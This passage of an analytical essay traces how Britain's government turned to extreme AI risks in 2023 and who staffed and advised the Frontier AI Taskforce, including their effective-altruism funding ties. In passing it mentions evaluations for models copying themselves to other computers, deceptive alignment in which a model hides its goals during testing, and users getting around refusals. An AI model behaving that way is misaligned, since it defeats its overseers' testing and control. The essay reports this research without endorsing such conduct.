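Effective altruists and rationalists welcomed Hogarth's essay. It "got a lot of things right", according to a post on the EA Forum, and someone who copied it onto LessWrong noted that it had apparently been the most read story on the newspaper's website. Their approval is evidence that they shared his concern, but not that he was a member of the movement. He also had a financial interest in the race he wanted to slow, as a small shareholder in Anthropic.

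Hogarth's appointment two months later is the best evidence that Downing Street noticed the essay, since ministers knew his views when they chose him. But they adopted none of the four ideas above. The closest match is Sunak's attempt to address a complaint Hogarth made in passing, that only private companies could examine the raw models, without oversight from governments or academics. Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the companies and announced the summit before he appointed Hogarth, so the appointment looks more like a result of the government's turn to extreme risks than its cause, unless Hogarth had been advising No 10 privately before June.

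### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work behind modern AI, said he had left Google so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had recently told CBS News that AGI might conceivably be less than five years away. He also called human extinction "not inconceivable".

Hinton agreed with many effective altruists about the risk, but his authority came from decades of research on neural networks, not from EA donors. It was also hard to dismiss his warnings as product promotion, because he had just left his job at Google, which sold AI products.

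No public evidence shows that Hinton's departure from Google changed a particular decision in Downing Street, but the timing fits well because he left early in the month when official language changed. In a speech on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks, a phrase that describes Hinton and Bengio much better than a Westminster think tank.

### The meeting on 24 May

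Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street as heads of the leading AI companies, and any prime minister who wanted to understand the technology would have had reason to meet them. Their companies also all had some connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind. Amodei's tie was closer, since Campos and Schiff place him in the EA movement itself.

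TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), by Billy Perrigo, gives the fullest account of the meeting. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He was worried that they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and asked them why. He then invited them to the summit planned for November and got each of them to agree that his government could test their latest models before release.

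If this account is right, the prime minister raised the extreme risks himself, without the companies having to press him. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo about the exchange over the declaration. We don't know whether they were from the government or the companies. Someone who worked for Sunak would have liked him to appear in command, and someone from a company might have preferred not to look like a lobbyist. Perrigo also quotes Hogarth and two senior staff of the AI Safety Institute by name. All three had an interest in a flattering account of the institute's founding, though he doesn't attribute the exchange to them.

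The dates also conflict. The declaration can only be the one-sentence statement on extinction, which came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, because its organisers had to collect the signatures before they published it. Or the sources, speaking more than a year later, may have mixed up two conversations. The account of the Taskforce may contain a similar mix-up. Perrigo writes that Sunak wanted access to the models so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers, but ministers had not given it that job in April.

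The joint statement from that day confirms that the four men discussed existential threats. It doesn't show who raised them, and it contains no invitation to a summit or promise of access. Sunak continued to court the industry, meeting Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, two days later. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) reports that they discussed growth and making Britain a "science and technology superpower".

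### The extinction statement and the summit

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, organised the statement of 30 May. But as UKTN's *AI extinction warning* (2023) reported, the signatories included Altman and the head of Google DeepMind, and the statement attracted attention because of people like them. Few newspapers would have led with the same sentence if the Center had issued it alone.

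Sunak responded to concern about the risk of extinction from AI by telling the public that "the government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He wanted to reassure people and didn't offer a new policy.

About a week later Sunak went to Washington, where he announced the summit and said that he and President Biden had agreed to work together on AI safety. The statement probably didn't prompt the summit, because a British prime minister doesn't normally announce a joint effort with an American president a week after his staff thought of it. If Perrigo's sources are right about the invitations, No 10 was already planning the summit on 24 May. The statement would then have helped Sunak to justify the summit, and perhaps to interest other governments in it.

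In his speech at a London technology conference on 12 June, Sunak said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety" and announced that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, but a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant.

### Competing explanations

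Sunak's turn to extreme AI risks is hard to imagine without ChatGPT. Its success explains why the Cabinet, the G7 group of rich democracies and the White House were all discussing AI within a few months of each other, but it explains much less well why Britain focused on the extreme risks. The US and the EU responded to the same chatbot differently, so something else must have turned Sunak's attention to extinction. Biden's executive order on AI that October concentrated on bias, lost jobs and national security, as ITPro Today reported, although it also included measures against AI-designed biological materials, while the EU carried on with its broad law.

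Sunak's temperament partly explains his government's turn to extreme AI risks. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that the speech he really wanted to give was about its opportunities. His optimism and his worry about extinction both begin with the belief that AI will become extremely powerful. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little reason to fear it. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill (2023) argued that people should take Sunak at his word, particularly because a summit on AI safety was unlikely to win him many votes.

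Gill also suggested that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office, may have seen leading the world's response to AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Others thought the government wanted influence after Brexit, and investment from American technology companies while the economy was weak.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a more specific reason, saying that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. White was defending the summit's narrow agenda on the eve of the summit, so he had a reason to make it sound deliberate. I still give his explanation considerable weight because it accounts for the choice of subject. A country that wanted to lead on AI bias or privacy would have had to compete with Brussels, which had been at work for years, while there was no established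 leader on extreme risks.

Many researchers and campaigners instead suspected the companies' influence. They argued that talk of superintelligence suited the laboratories because it distracted politicians from regulating products already on sale, and that Sunak went along with it to attract the laboratories to London. Hassabis did praise the summit's focus, saying that nobody should wait until AGI is imminent to discuss its risks. But some people at the laboratories had worried about these risks long before they had any products to protect. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011.

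The government's next request also fits this explanation poorly. According to TIME, in the weeks after the June speech officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and the officials gave up when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. If the companies had designed the policy, they would not have included that request, though they had enough power to get it withdrawn.

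Advisers inside No 10 were probably in the best position to change Sunak's mind, but we know the least about what they said. Matt Clifford, who already took catastrophic risks seriously, became an adviser on the Taskforce at the start of the month in which ministers began to speak differently about AI risks. The timing suggests he may have influenced Sunak, but nobody has published his advice from those weeks, so we can't tell whether he persuaded the prime minister or helped him do what he already wanted to do.

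Groups with ties to effective altruism also contributed to the government's change of focus. Such groups were behind both of the spring's famous open letters, and Oxford and Cambridge researchers had spent years making "existential risk" a phrase that officials could put in a white paper. CLTR itself attributed the change to outside events. Its response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), said that a lot had happened in AI since March, including greater concern about risks to society as a whole. This is weak evidence that the groups had little influence, because CLTR had no reason to boast to the officials it was trying to persuade.

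Even if the Center for AI Safety had never organised its statement, Hinton would still have left Google and Sunak would still have met the three executives on 24 May. Sunak would probably still have held a summit, though perhaps with less public alarm behind it and more about ordinary harms on the agenda. It is much harder to say what would have happened without the effective altruism movement's earlier work, because it had helped to shape some of the people Sunak listened to. When Amodei told the prime minister that AI could be catastrophic, he was representing a company, but he was also drawing on ideas that effective altruists had spent years developing.

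## Who advised and staffed the Taskforce, and what were their ties?

Little is public about what Sunak's advisers told him in the spring of 2023, but over the next six months the government named the people and organisations it brought into the Taskforce. Several had received money from EA donors or worked for organisations that had. Very few called themselves effective altruists. Four of the seven members of the first advisory board (three security officials and a family doctor) had no known tie to the movement.

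### Ian Hogarth and his investments

Hogarth chaired the Taskforce from June 2023 and went on to chair AISI. Ministers had modelled the team on the Vaccine Taskforce, which the venture capitalist Kate Bingham had run during the pandemic. The government said it chose Hogarth for his commercial experience and his contacts across the AI industry. That background also gave him a conflict of interest, because he owned shares in companies that his team might test or hire.

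Four of his holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register that officials last updated in February 2025:

- Anthropic, one of the three companies that had promised Sunak access to their models
- Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety
- Lakera, which sells protection against attacks on AI applications
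- Stability AI, which makes image generators

Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a London AI company, although officials considered it out of scope. He received what the shares were worth when he became chair in June 2023, rather than their value on the day he sold them. This removed any incentive to use his position to raise their price before selling.

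He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information to outside businesses. The rules were looser for Plural, his venture capital fund, where he remained a general partner. He had to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope and give up any direct economic interest in those companies, but he could keep an indirect interest as a minority passive investor in a fund.

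The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave no dates for the sales. The dates matter most for Faculty, which the Taskforce hired in October 2023. If Hogarth still held his Faculty shares then, the agreement required him to leave the hiring decision to others. Press reports in September 2023 also listed Helsing, a European company that makes AI for the military, among his past investments. The register doesn't name Helsing, though it mentions other holdings that officials considered unrelated to his work.

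Hogarth's Anthropic shares were a commercial conflict of interest that officials had to manage, not a funding tie to effective altruism. He had invested in a company whose founders had links to the movement, but no EA donor is known to have paid him. The conflict would have existed even if he had known nothing about effective altruism. Effective altruists were certainly interested in him. Effective Altruism UK reported his appointment in its July newsletter, and someone posted the Taskforce's job advertisement on the EA Forum. His essay on "God-like AI" shows that he shared their concern about AI.

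### Matt Clifford

Clifford was involved earlier than anyone else on the advisory board. According to TIME, he helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023, and he writes on his own website that he led the design work. He became vice-chair of the board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. He also chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and had co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a firm that helps people start companies. The firm's backers now include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Clifford now works for Anthropic.

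In June 2023 Clifford spoke at EA Global in London, one of the movement's main conferences. He encouraged anyone who cared about AI safety to look for a job or a secondment in government, because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He said most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that most people in that room would know, and cautioned that talk of the apocalypse rarely works on policymakers. He also said that ARIA's new programme directors would have a "pretty good overlap with some prominent EA cause areas".

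An adviser to the prime minister was recruiting for the government at an EA conference, and he clearly regarded effective altruists as useful people to have in Whitehall. This is the best single piece of evidence that somebody senior wanted them there. He addressed the audience as people whose arguments he knew and took seriously, but a friendly outsider would do the same, so this doesn't show that he was an effective altruist himself.

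A government spokesperson said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", which leaves open whether he had looser ties to it. Clifford later told ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and China, that when he visited Beijing before the summit, researchers there sorted the risks of AI much as a post on the EA Forum would. He added that he didn't know enough about the history of the discussion to say whether one had led to the other. The comparison shows that he knew the movement's writing well enough to recognise its categories. In the terms used here, he had a shared concern, and more contact with the movement than most people who share it.

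### The rest of the board

Paul Christiano had the strongest ties on the board, through both funding and career. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and, that November, another $1.25 million meant to last two years. According to press reports, ARC also received $3.25 million through SFF and $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, and it promised to return the FTX money after the exchange collapsed. Campos and Schiff also give Christiano a place in the movement.

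ARC was also the parent of ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's first partners, so Christiano was advising a government team that worked with his own organisation. This was a more immediate conflict than his views about the future of humanity. In its first report, the Taskforce said only that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. It still had reason to want him, since few people had worked on the problem for as long.

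Yoshua Bengio is harder to classify. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded his institute in Montreal, Mila, a four-year grant of $2.4 million for research on AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), $1.6 million of this was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. The rest went to two professors at McGill University. Open Philanthropy also lists $237,931 for another research project at Mila, and an undated Open Philanthropy grant provided $2 million over two years.

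This is a fairly large funding tie. But Bengio was already among the most famous researchers in the field when the first grant arrived, and that four-year grant had ended by the time he joined the board. He also had a professorship, a large institute and soon a Turing Award to rely on if he disagreed with a donor. He would probably have been invited onto any government's AI board without EA money, whereas Christiano's organisation would have looked very different without it.

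Three members came from the national security side of government. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and had worked on online harms and crime in his 18 years as a civil servant. Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, had been an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. Hogarth said they were included because an AI system that writes software well could help with hacking, and one that models biology well could help with weapons. Security officials can worry about both risks without holding any particular theory about future generations.

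The seventh member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth wanted her to speak about AI in daily use, such as the effect of chatbots on medical diagnosis. People who call the board a group of doomers tend to leave out her and the three officials.

The board's importance is uncertain. Hogarth promised in September to announce further members, but the Taskforce did not mention the board in its second report seven weeks later. Meanwhile, the researchers and civil servants were doing the daily work.

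### Researchers and officials

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, had all three of the stronger kinds of tie. He called himself "EA-adjacent", a weak stated tie. He was affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Several EA donors had funded his research.

Press reports put one of David Krueger's grants from Open Philanthropy at $1 million. Open Philanthropy's own notices record $250,000 to Cambridge over four years for his research and $140,050 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, for its work with him. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of EA donors, added $200,000 for computing in February 2021, according to its notice *David Krueger*. Together these three grants come to about $590,000. The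 press reports quoted a stated purpose for the $1 million, so there may well be a further grant, but public records support only the lower figure.

Krueger wrote in a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk. The donors chose someone who already agreed with them, and their money allowed him to train more students and run larger experiments.

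Krueger's part in the Taskforce was smaller than some accounts suggest. The government's October notice referred to two research directors, but the Frontier AI Taskforce gave that title only to Yarin Gal in its first report. Krueger was to help plan the research before the summit, and Computer Weekly called his role consultative. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with Krueger, that he left in early 2024 after six months. Krueger said in the interview that human extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments changed course.

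Gal led a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post there while he directed the Taskforce's research. Working at Oxford is not in itself a tie to effective altruism, although Oxford and Cambridge have both housed EA-funded institutes. Gal has no known tie to the movement, but confirming that he has none would require checking his grants.

Nitarshan Rajkumar may have mattered more than either professor because he arrived earlier. Michelle Donelan recruited him, and he interrupted his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023. He was the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found there in June. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. Hogarth was praising a colleague and probably exaggerated somewhat, but government documents rarely credit a named junior adviser with influence. Rajkumar was also working at DSIT during the weeks when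 ministers' language changed.

Krueger was one of Rajkumar's PhD supervisors. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Krueger partly because it thought a professor with his own laboratory could produce "a steady pipeline of new safety researchers". No evidence shows that the grant paid for Rajkumar's studies or shaped his advice, so this is at most a weak career tie.

Chiara Gerosa, a civil servant who supported the Taskforce, also taught on an introductory AI safety course for policy professionals. BlueDot Impact, which received money from Effective Ventures, organised the course. It covered extreme risks from AI and how to govern them, so her teaching suggests that she took these risks seriously. This part-time career tie doesn't show whether she accepted the rest of effective altruism, and officials with outside expertise often teach.

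Ollie Ilott, who directed the Taskforce's civil service team, has no known EA ties. He had run Sunak's domestic private office in Downing Street and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Prime ministers do not like to give up their senior private secretaries, so his appointment shows how much Sunak cared about the project.

In October the Frontier AI Taskforce announced two more recruits with very different specialities. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, and her time on CLTR's board gave her a clear career tie to effective altruism. Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and had previously led Twitter's team on ethics and accountability in machine learning. She had just helped to organise the largest public event at which volunteers tried to make chatbots misbehave. Hogarth brought her in to work on AI's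 effects on society as well as on technical safety, which suggests that the Taskforce was not concerned only with extinction.

### The eleven partners

The Taskforce named six partner organisations in September. The government added three in October, in a notice that Dean (2023) reproduced in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*. The Taskforce named the last two on 30 October. The partners had different arrangements with the Taskforce. Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific had contracts, the Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders, and the Taskforce said only that it would be "engaging with" Redwood Research and RAND.

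| Partner | Task | Money from EA donors |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assess risks just beyond the abilities of existing models | Yes, through its parent ARC |
| Redwood Research | Contribute to the same work | Not checked |
| RAND | Contribute to the same work | Yes |
| Trail of Bits | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity | Not checked |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of models' effects on society | Yes |
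| Center for AI Safety | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists | Yes |
| Advai | Look for weaknesses in frontier systems | Not checked |
| Faculty | Measure how much language models could help an unskilled wrongdoer | Not checked |
| Gryphon Scientific | Find out whether language models could speed up the life sciences | Not checked |
| Apollo Research | Study how people could lose control of AI systems | Not checked |
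| OpenMined | Build technical infrastructure for safety research across governments | Yes |

ARC Evals had the most relevant experience, having tested some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release to see whether they were capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means copying themselves to other computers and obtaining what they need to keep running. Apollo looked for deceptive alignment, a related danger in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during testing but pursues other goals later.

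The Center for AI Safety depended heavily on a single donor. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Two more grants arrived before the Taskforce named the center as a partner. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists $1.4 million in February 2023 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes (*Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*), and $4 million in April (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). The three grants came to about $10.6 million, twice the $5.16 million that the press usually reported.

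However, the donor was already preparing to end its funding. In October 2023, the month before the summit, it awarded the Center a $1.9 million "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had meanwhile become an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. For a body that wanted independent advice about AI companies, his link to xAI deserved at least as much attention as the grants.

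The press missed OpenMined because the Taskforce announced it later than the others. OpenMined had received only $28,320 from Open Philanthropy before September 2023, when it won $6 million. Good Ventures' *OpenMined — Software for AI Audits* explains that the money was for software that would let outsiders examine advanced AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets. The Taskforce wanted something very similar a month later. Perhaps the donor and the government talked to each other, but companies' unwillingness to hand over their models was an obvious problem for both.

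The Collective Intelligence Project works on how the public could have more say over new technology. It started with FTX money passed on by an intermediary, and in 2023 one of its founders asked the EA community for more funding and expertise. Yet the Taskforce gave it the work on social effects, which critics feared EA-funded groups would push aside.

RAND is a long-established American research institute funded mainly by government contracts. It received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an article hostile to both organizations. Even with that sum, RAND would be much less dependent on EA money than the Center for AI Safety was.

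The remaining four firms could support themselves with other clients. Faculty had worked for the British government for nearly ten years, building an early warning system for Covid-19 with the NHS and helping the Home Office to find Islamic State propaganda. Gryphon Scientific advised governments on public health and biodefence. Advai grew out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence, according to the company's announcement of its new work (Carruthers, 2023). Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' part of the work, had also led the safety evaluation of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. All four firms may also have received EA grants, but their experience gave the government clear reasons to hire them.

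### How many had a tie?

The seven board members and eleven partners make eighteen cases. The share with a link to effective altruism depends on what one counts.

| What counts as a link | Board members (of 7) | Partners (of 11) | Share of all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging to the movement, by their own account or that of Campos and Schiff | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| EA donors had founded the organisation or were major funders of it by June 2023 | 1 | 3 | 22% |
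| Any known funding, career or stated tie | 2 | 5 | 39% |
| Any of those, or a clear shared concern about AI catastrophe | 3 | 7 | 56% |
| Agreeing to help the government study serious risks from AI | 7 | 11 | 100% |

Only Christiano fits the definition in the first row. The second row adds ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and the Collective Intelligence Project, and the third adds Bengio, OpenMined and RAND. The fourth adds Clifford, Apollo and Redwood, whose only known connection is a shared concern. The last definition covers everybody, including the director of GCHQ, so it is useless for detecting a movement's influence.

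The third row seems the fairest measure of how many ties there were, but its total of seven is a minimum because six partners are unchecked. If all six have EA grants, the total would rise to thirteen, or 72 per cent. Redwood and Apollo are the most likely to have them, because they work on the problems that EA donors most like to fund. Christiano and ARC Evals are one tie counted twice, and counting it once would reduce the total of seven to six out of seventeen, or 35 per cent.

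The share of partners with EA funding also depends on which partners are counted. In September 2023 a press count found that EA donors had funded three of four partners. It included only the four with their own entries in the Taskforce's list and left out RAND and Redwood, which Hogarth had mentioned under ARC Evals. With those two included, at least four of six had a funding tie to EA donors. By the end of October, at least five of eleven did. The press was right that EA money was common among the first partners, but it became less dominant as the Taskforce hired more commercial firms, unless those firms had EA funding that has not been identified.

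Among the leaders and staff named above, ties were about as common as on the full list. Krueger, Leung and Gerosa each had one, while Hogarth, Gal, Ilott and Chowdhury had none known. Rajkumar could be counted either way. A random sample of British AI experts would surely have contained far fewer people with such ties. One possible explanation is that the movement's sympathisers inside government picked their friends. Another is that the government needed a rare skill, and many of the people who had it were already paid with EA money.

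### Who else could have tested the models?

AI companies had the most people able to test a frontier model in 2023. Hogarth did not want to rely on them, because they would have been "marking their own homework". University researchers were more independent, but few could afford the computing power for large experiments. The Frontier AI Taskforce called this the "compute divide" in its second report and supported a new supercomputer in Bristol to narrow it. Security consultants and biologists knew their fields, but most had little experience of frontier models.

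That left a few small non-profits, and ARC Evals was one of the only ones that had tested leading companies' models for dangerous abilities before release. Even a minister with no interest in effective altruism would probably have been sent to the same people for an independent test that summer. But these people had the skills partly because EA donors had paid for this work when hardly anyone else would. The shortage therefore weakens the charge of favouritism, but it also makes the donors' earlier spending look more important.

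Hogarth called recruitment the hardest challenge of building the Taskforce. AI researchers' pay had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered them prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. He measured progress by the team's combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from Rajkumar's three in June to 50 by September and 150 by the end of October. This measure can overstate the growth of a team that hires senior people, since one researcher with 15 years' experience adds as much as five with three years each. But the number of researchers also grew, and by February 2024 AISI had hired another 23 since October, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

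An employer that pays less and offers a mission will mostly attract people who already believe in the mission. An engineer at an AI company who thinks AI could kill everyone is much more likely to take a pay cut to test models for the government than an equally good, equally paid colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Effective altruists could therefore be overrepresented among the applicants even if no one favoured them, particularly because the advertisement appeared on their forum and Clifford made his appeal at their conference. The September team included people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft.

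Clifford told ChinaTalk that hiring many talented people at the start made it easier for AISI to hire more, and that they came because they could see how their work would make a difference. After a trip to California, Hogarth thanked AI researchers there for "telling their network to join". Start-ups normally recruit this way, but it tends to bring in people who share the first hires' friends and opinions.

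The shortage explains the choice of testers much better than the choice of advisers. Testing whether a model could copy itself took skills that few people had. But many people could have helped decide whether that question was more urgent than how employers or the police were using AI. Trade unionists, privacy lawyers and consumer groups had strong views on the subject and could have advised on it without knowing how to train a language model. Of the seven people on the first board, only Stokes-Lampard came from outside technology and national security.

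## How did these groups reach ministers, officials and the Bletchley summit?

Groups with EA donors could reach the government without a seat on the Taskforce's board, by publishing proposals, briefing advisers, lending staff and commenting on official drafts. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) between them did all four, and the government listened to both. CLTR helped with a government paper on how AI companies should manage safety, published five days before the Bletchley summit. But ministers did not adopt the two groups' toughest proposal, a licence for the most dangerous models.

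Some of these contacts are documented, meaning that the government or a participant has publicly described them. Others are only reported, meaning that journalists relied on private papers or unnamed people. A link is inferred when it rests on timing or similar wording.

### The July paper on frontier AI

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and set out a plan for regulating them. Four of its 24 authors, including Markus Anderljung, belonged to GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone was head of AI policy at CLTR; both think tanks were EA-funded. Eight authors were affiliated with AI companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. The authors thanked 34 people for comments, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

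The authors did not all endorse every claim. One wrote in a LessWrong discussion, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that having many co-authors often weakens recommendations, but considered the trade-off worthwhile. The same author worried that loud calls for regulation from industry could backfire, because people might suspect ulterior motives.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could prove dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety and global security". Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out unprecedented cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. They included models that only "could" be dangerous because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was. They did not think any model then in use was this dangerous, but thought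 the next generation might be. They left out narrow systems, such as those built only to design toxic molecules, because their makers could foresee the harm and more targeted rules would suit them better. They acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a law.

They saw three difficulties for regulators:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and testing every possible task is nearly impossible. Users sometimes find new abilities after release. They discovered, for example, that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.
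- **Deployment safety.** A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same ability can also be useful or harmful. A model that writes good advertising copy can write propaganda too.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one costs far less. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to a language model called LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms.

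These difficulties begin before any hospital or bank uses the model. The government's March white paper had left AI to existing regulators, each responsible for its own field. Anderljung and colleagues thought that this approach would miss some of the most severe risks, and that governments also needed to oversee how companies develop models. They proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would agree on safe practice. At a minimum, developers would test for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine the model, base the decision to release it on the results, and watch for new problems afterwards.
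- **Registration and reporting.** Companies would tell regulators what they were building. Audits and protection for whistleblowers would help to keep them honest.
- **Enforcement.** A regulator could name and fine companies that broke the standards. The strictest option was a licence, like the approval a drug needs before it goes on sale. Companies might need one to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to train it, since thieves can steal a model before its release.

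Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and would make sense only for AI that could cause large-scale harm. They warned that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead, and that a regulator with too little expertise is easily captured. Whittlestone was firmer in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, writing that some form of licensing would probably be necessary. She also wanted competition rules, and legal liability for some harms even when a company had complied with its licence.

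### The briefing at No 10

CLTR presented the paper at 10 Downing Street, according to press reports based on an August 2023 update by CLTR. The prime minister's special advisers on AI attended, along with a director and a deputy director from DSIT. The DSIT titles are probably civil service grades below the department's leadership, but officials at that level often oversee the drafting of policy. CLTR's update is not public, so the meeting is classed as reported. CLTR is unlikely to have invented the meeting, but may have exaggerated its importance.

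CLTR's presentation must have taken place in July or August. By then Sunak had announced the summit, three companies had promised access to their models, and the Taskforce had put safety research first. The presentation can't have caused any of this, but it could still have affected the Taskforce's new name, the precise subject of the summit and the decision on whether to legislate.

CLTR and GovAI also had documented contact with officials through research interviews. For GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone interviewed government staff who worked on AI policy, as well as think tank researchers and employees of AI companies. Officials who give such interviews also learn what the researchers are about to propose. The paper proposed a voluntary pilot scheme in which companies would tell the government's Office for Artificial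 Intelligence how much computing power they had used for their largest new models and what their tests had found.

The AI companies had a more direct route to Sunak than CLTR, which is only known to have reached his advisers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026), and the chief executives of all three leading laboratories had met him in May.

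### What the government took from the paper

By the end of the summit, the government had done something similar to four of the paper's six main proposals.

| Proposal in July 2023 | Government policy by 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Treat frontier AI as a separate class | Used the term for the Taskforce and the summit |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Agreed a voluntary testing plan with companies and other governments |
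| Let outside experts examine models | Hired outside testers and founded AISI |
| Make companies report to regulators | Encouraged them to share information voluntarily |
| Give a regulator power to punish companies | Not adopted |
| License the riskiest models | Not adopted |

The dates make this result less impressive for the authors than it looks. Sunak announced the companies' promise of access in a speech on 12 June, before the paper was published in July, and Whittlestone welcomed it in her post about the paper. Sunak also called the three companies "frontier labs" in that speech, so he did not get the word "frontier" from the paper.

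Official wording is more revealing. In September, ministers said the Taskforce's new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had also written "could" and paired public safety with global security. Somebody at DSIT had probably read their work, though this is inferred from the close match in wording.

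Officials used a different definition for the summit. The definition in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) depended only on how advanced a general-purpose model was and whether it could perform "a wide variety of tasks". It therefore included leading models even if they were harmless, while the July definition included only models that might be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues did, however, suggest looking first at models that advance the state of the art.

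Officials wrote that they had built on definitions from both civil society and companies. The closest known match to the summit's definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late July. The Forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. GovAI and CLTR may have helped to make the term respectable in Whitehall, but the summit's definition more likely came from the industry.

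Ministers clearly rejected licensing for the time being. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said on 26 October, in a speech that a user posted to the EA Forum as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said the government would build its own ability to evaluate models instead. Anderljung and colleagues had also warned against hurried rules, so the two sides were closer on licensing than they sound. They were further apart on reporting, where Whittlestone wanted the government to work towards a legal reporting duty for companies that train the largest models. Ministers had raised that possibility in March, and CLTR and GovAI would surely have got at least that duty if they had been directing policy.

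### Secondments

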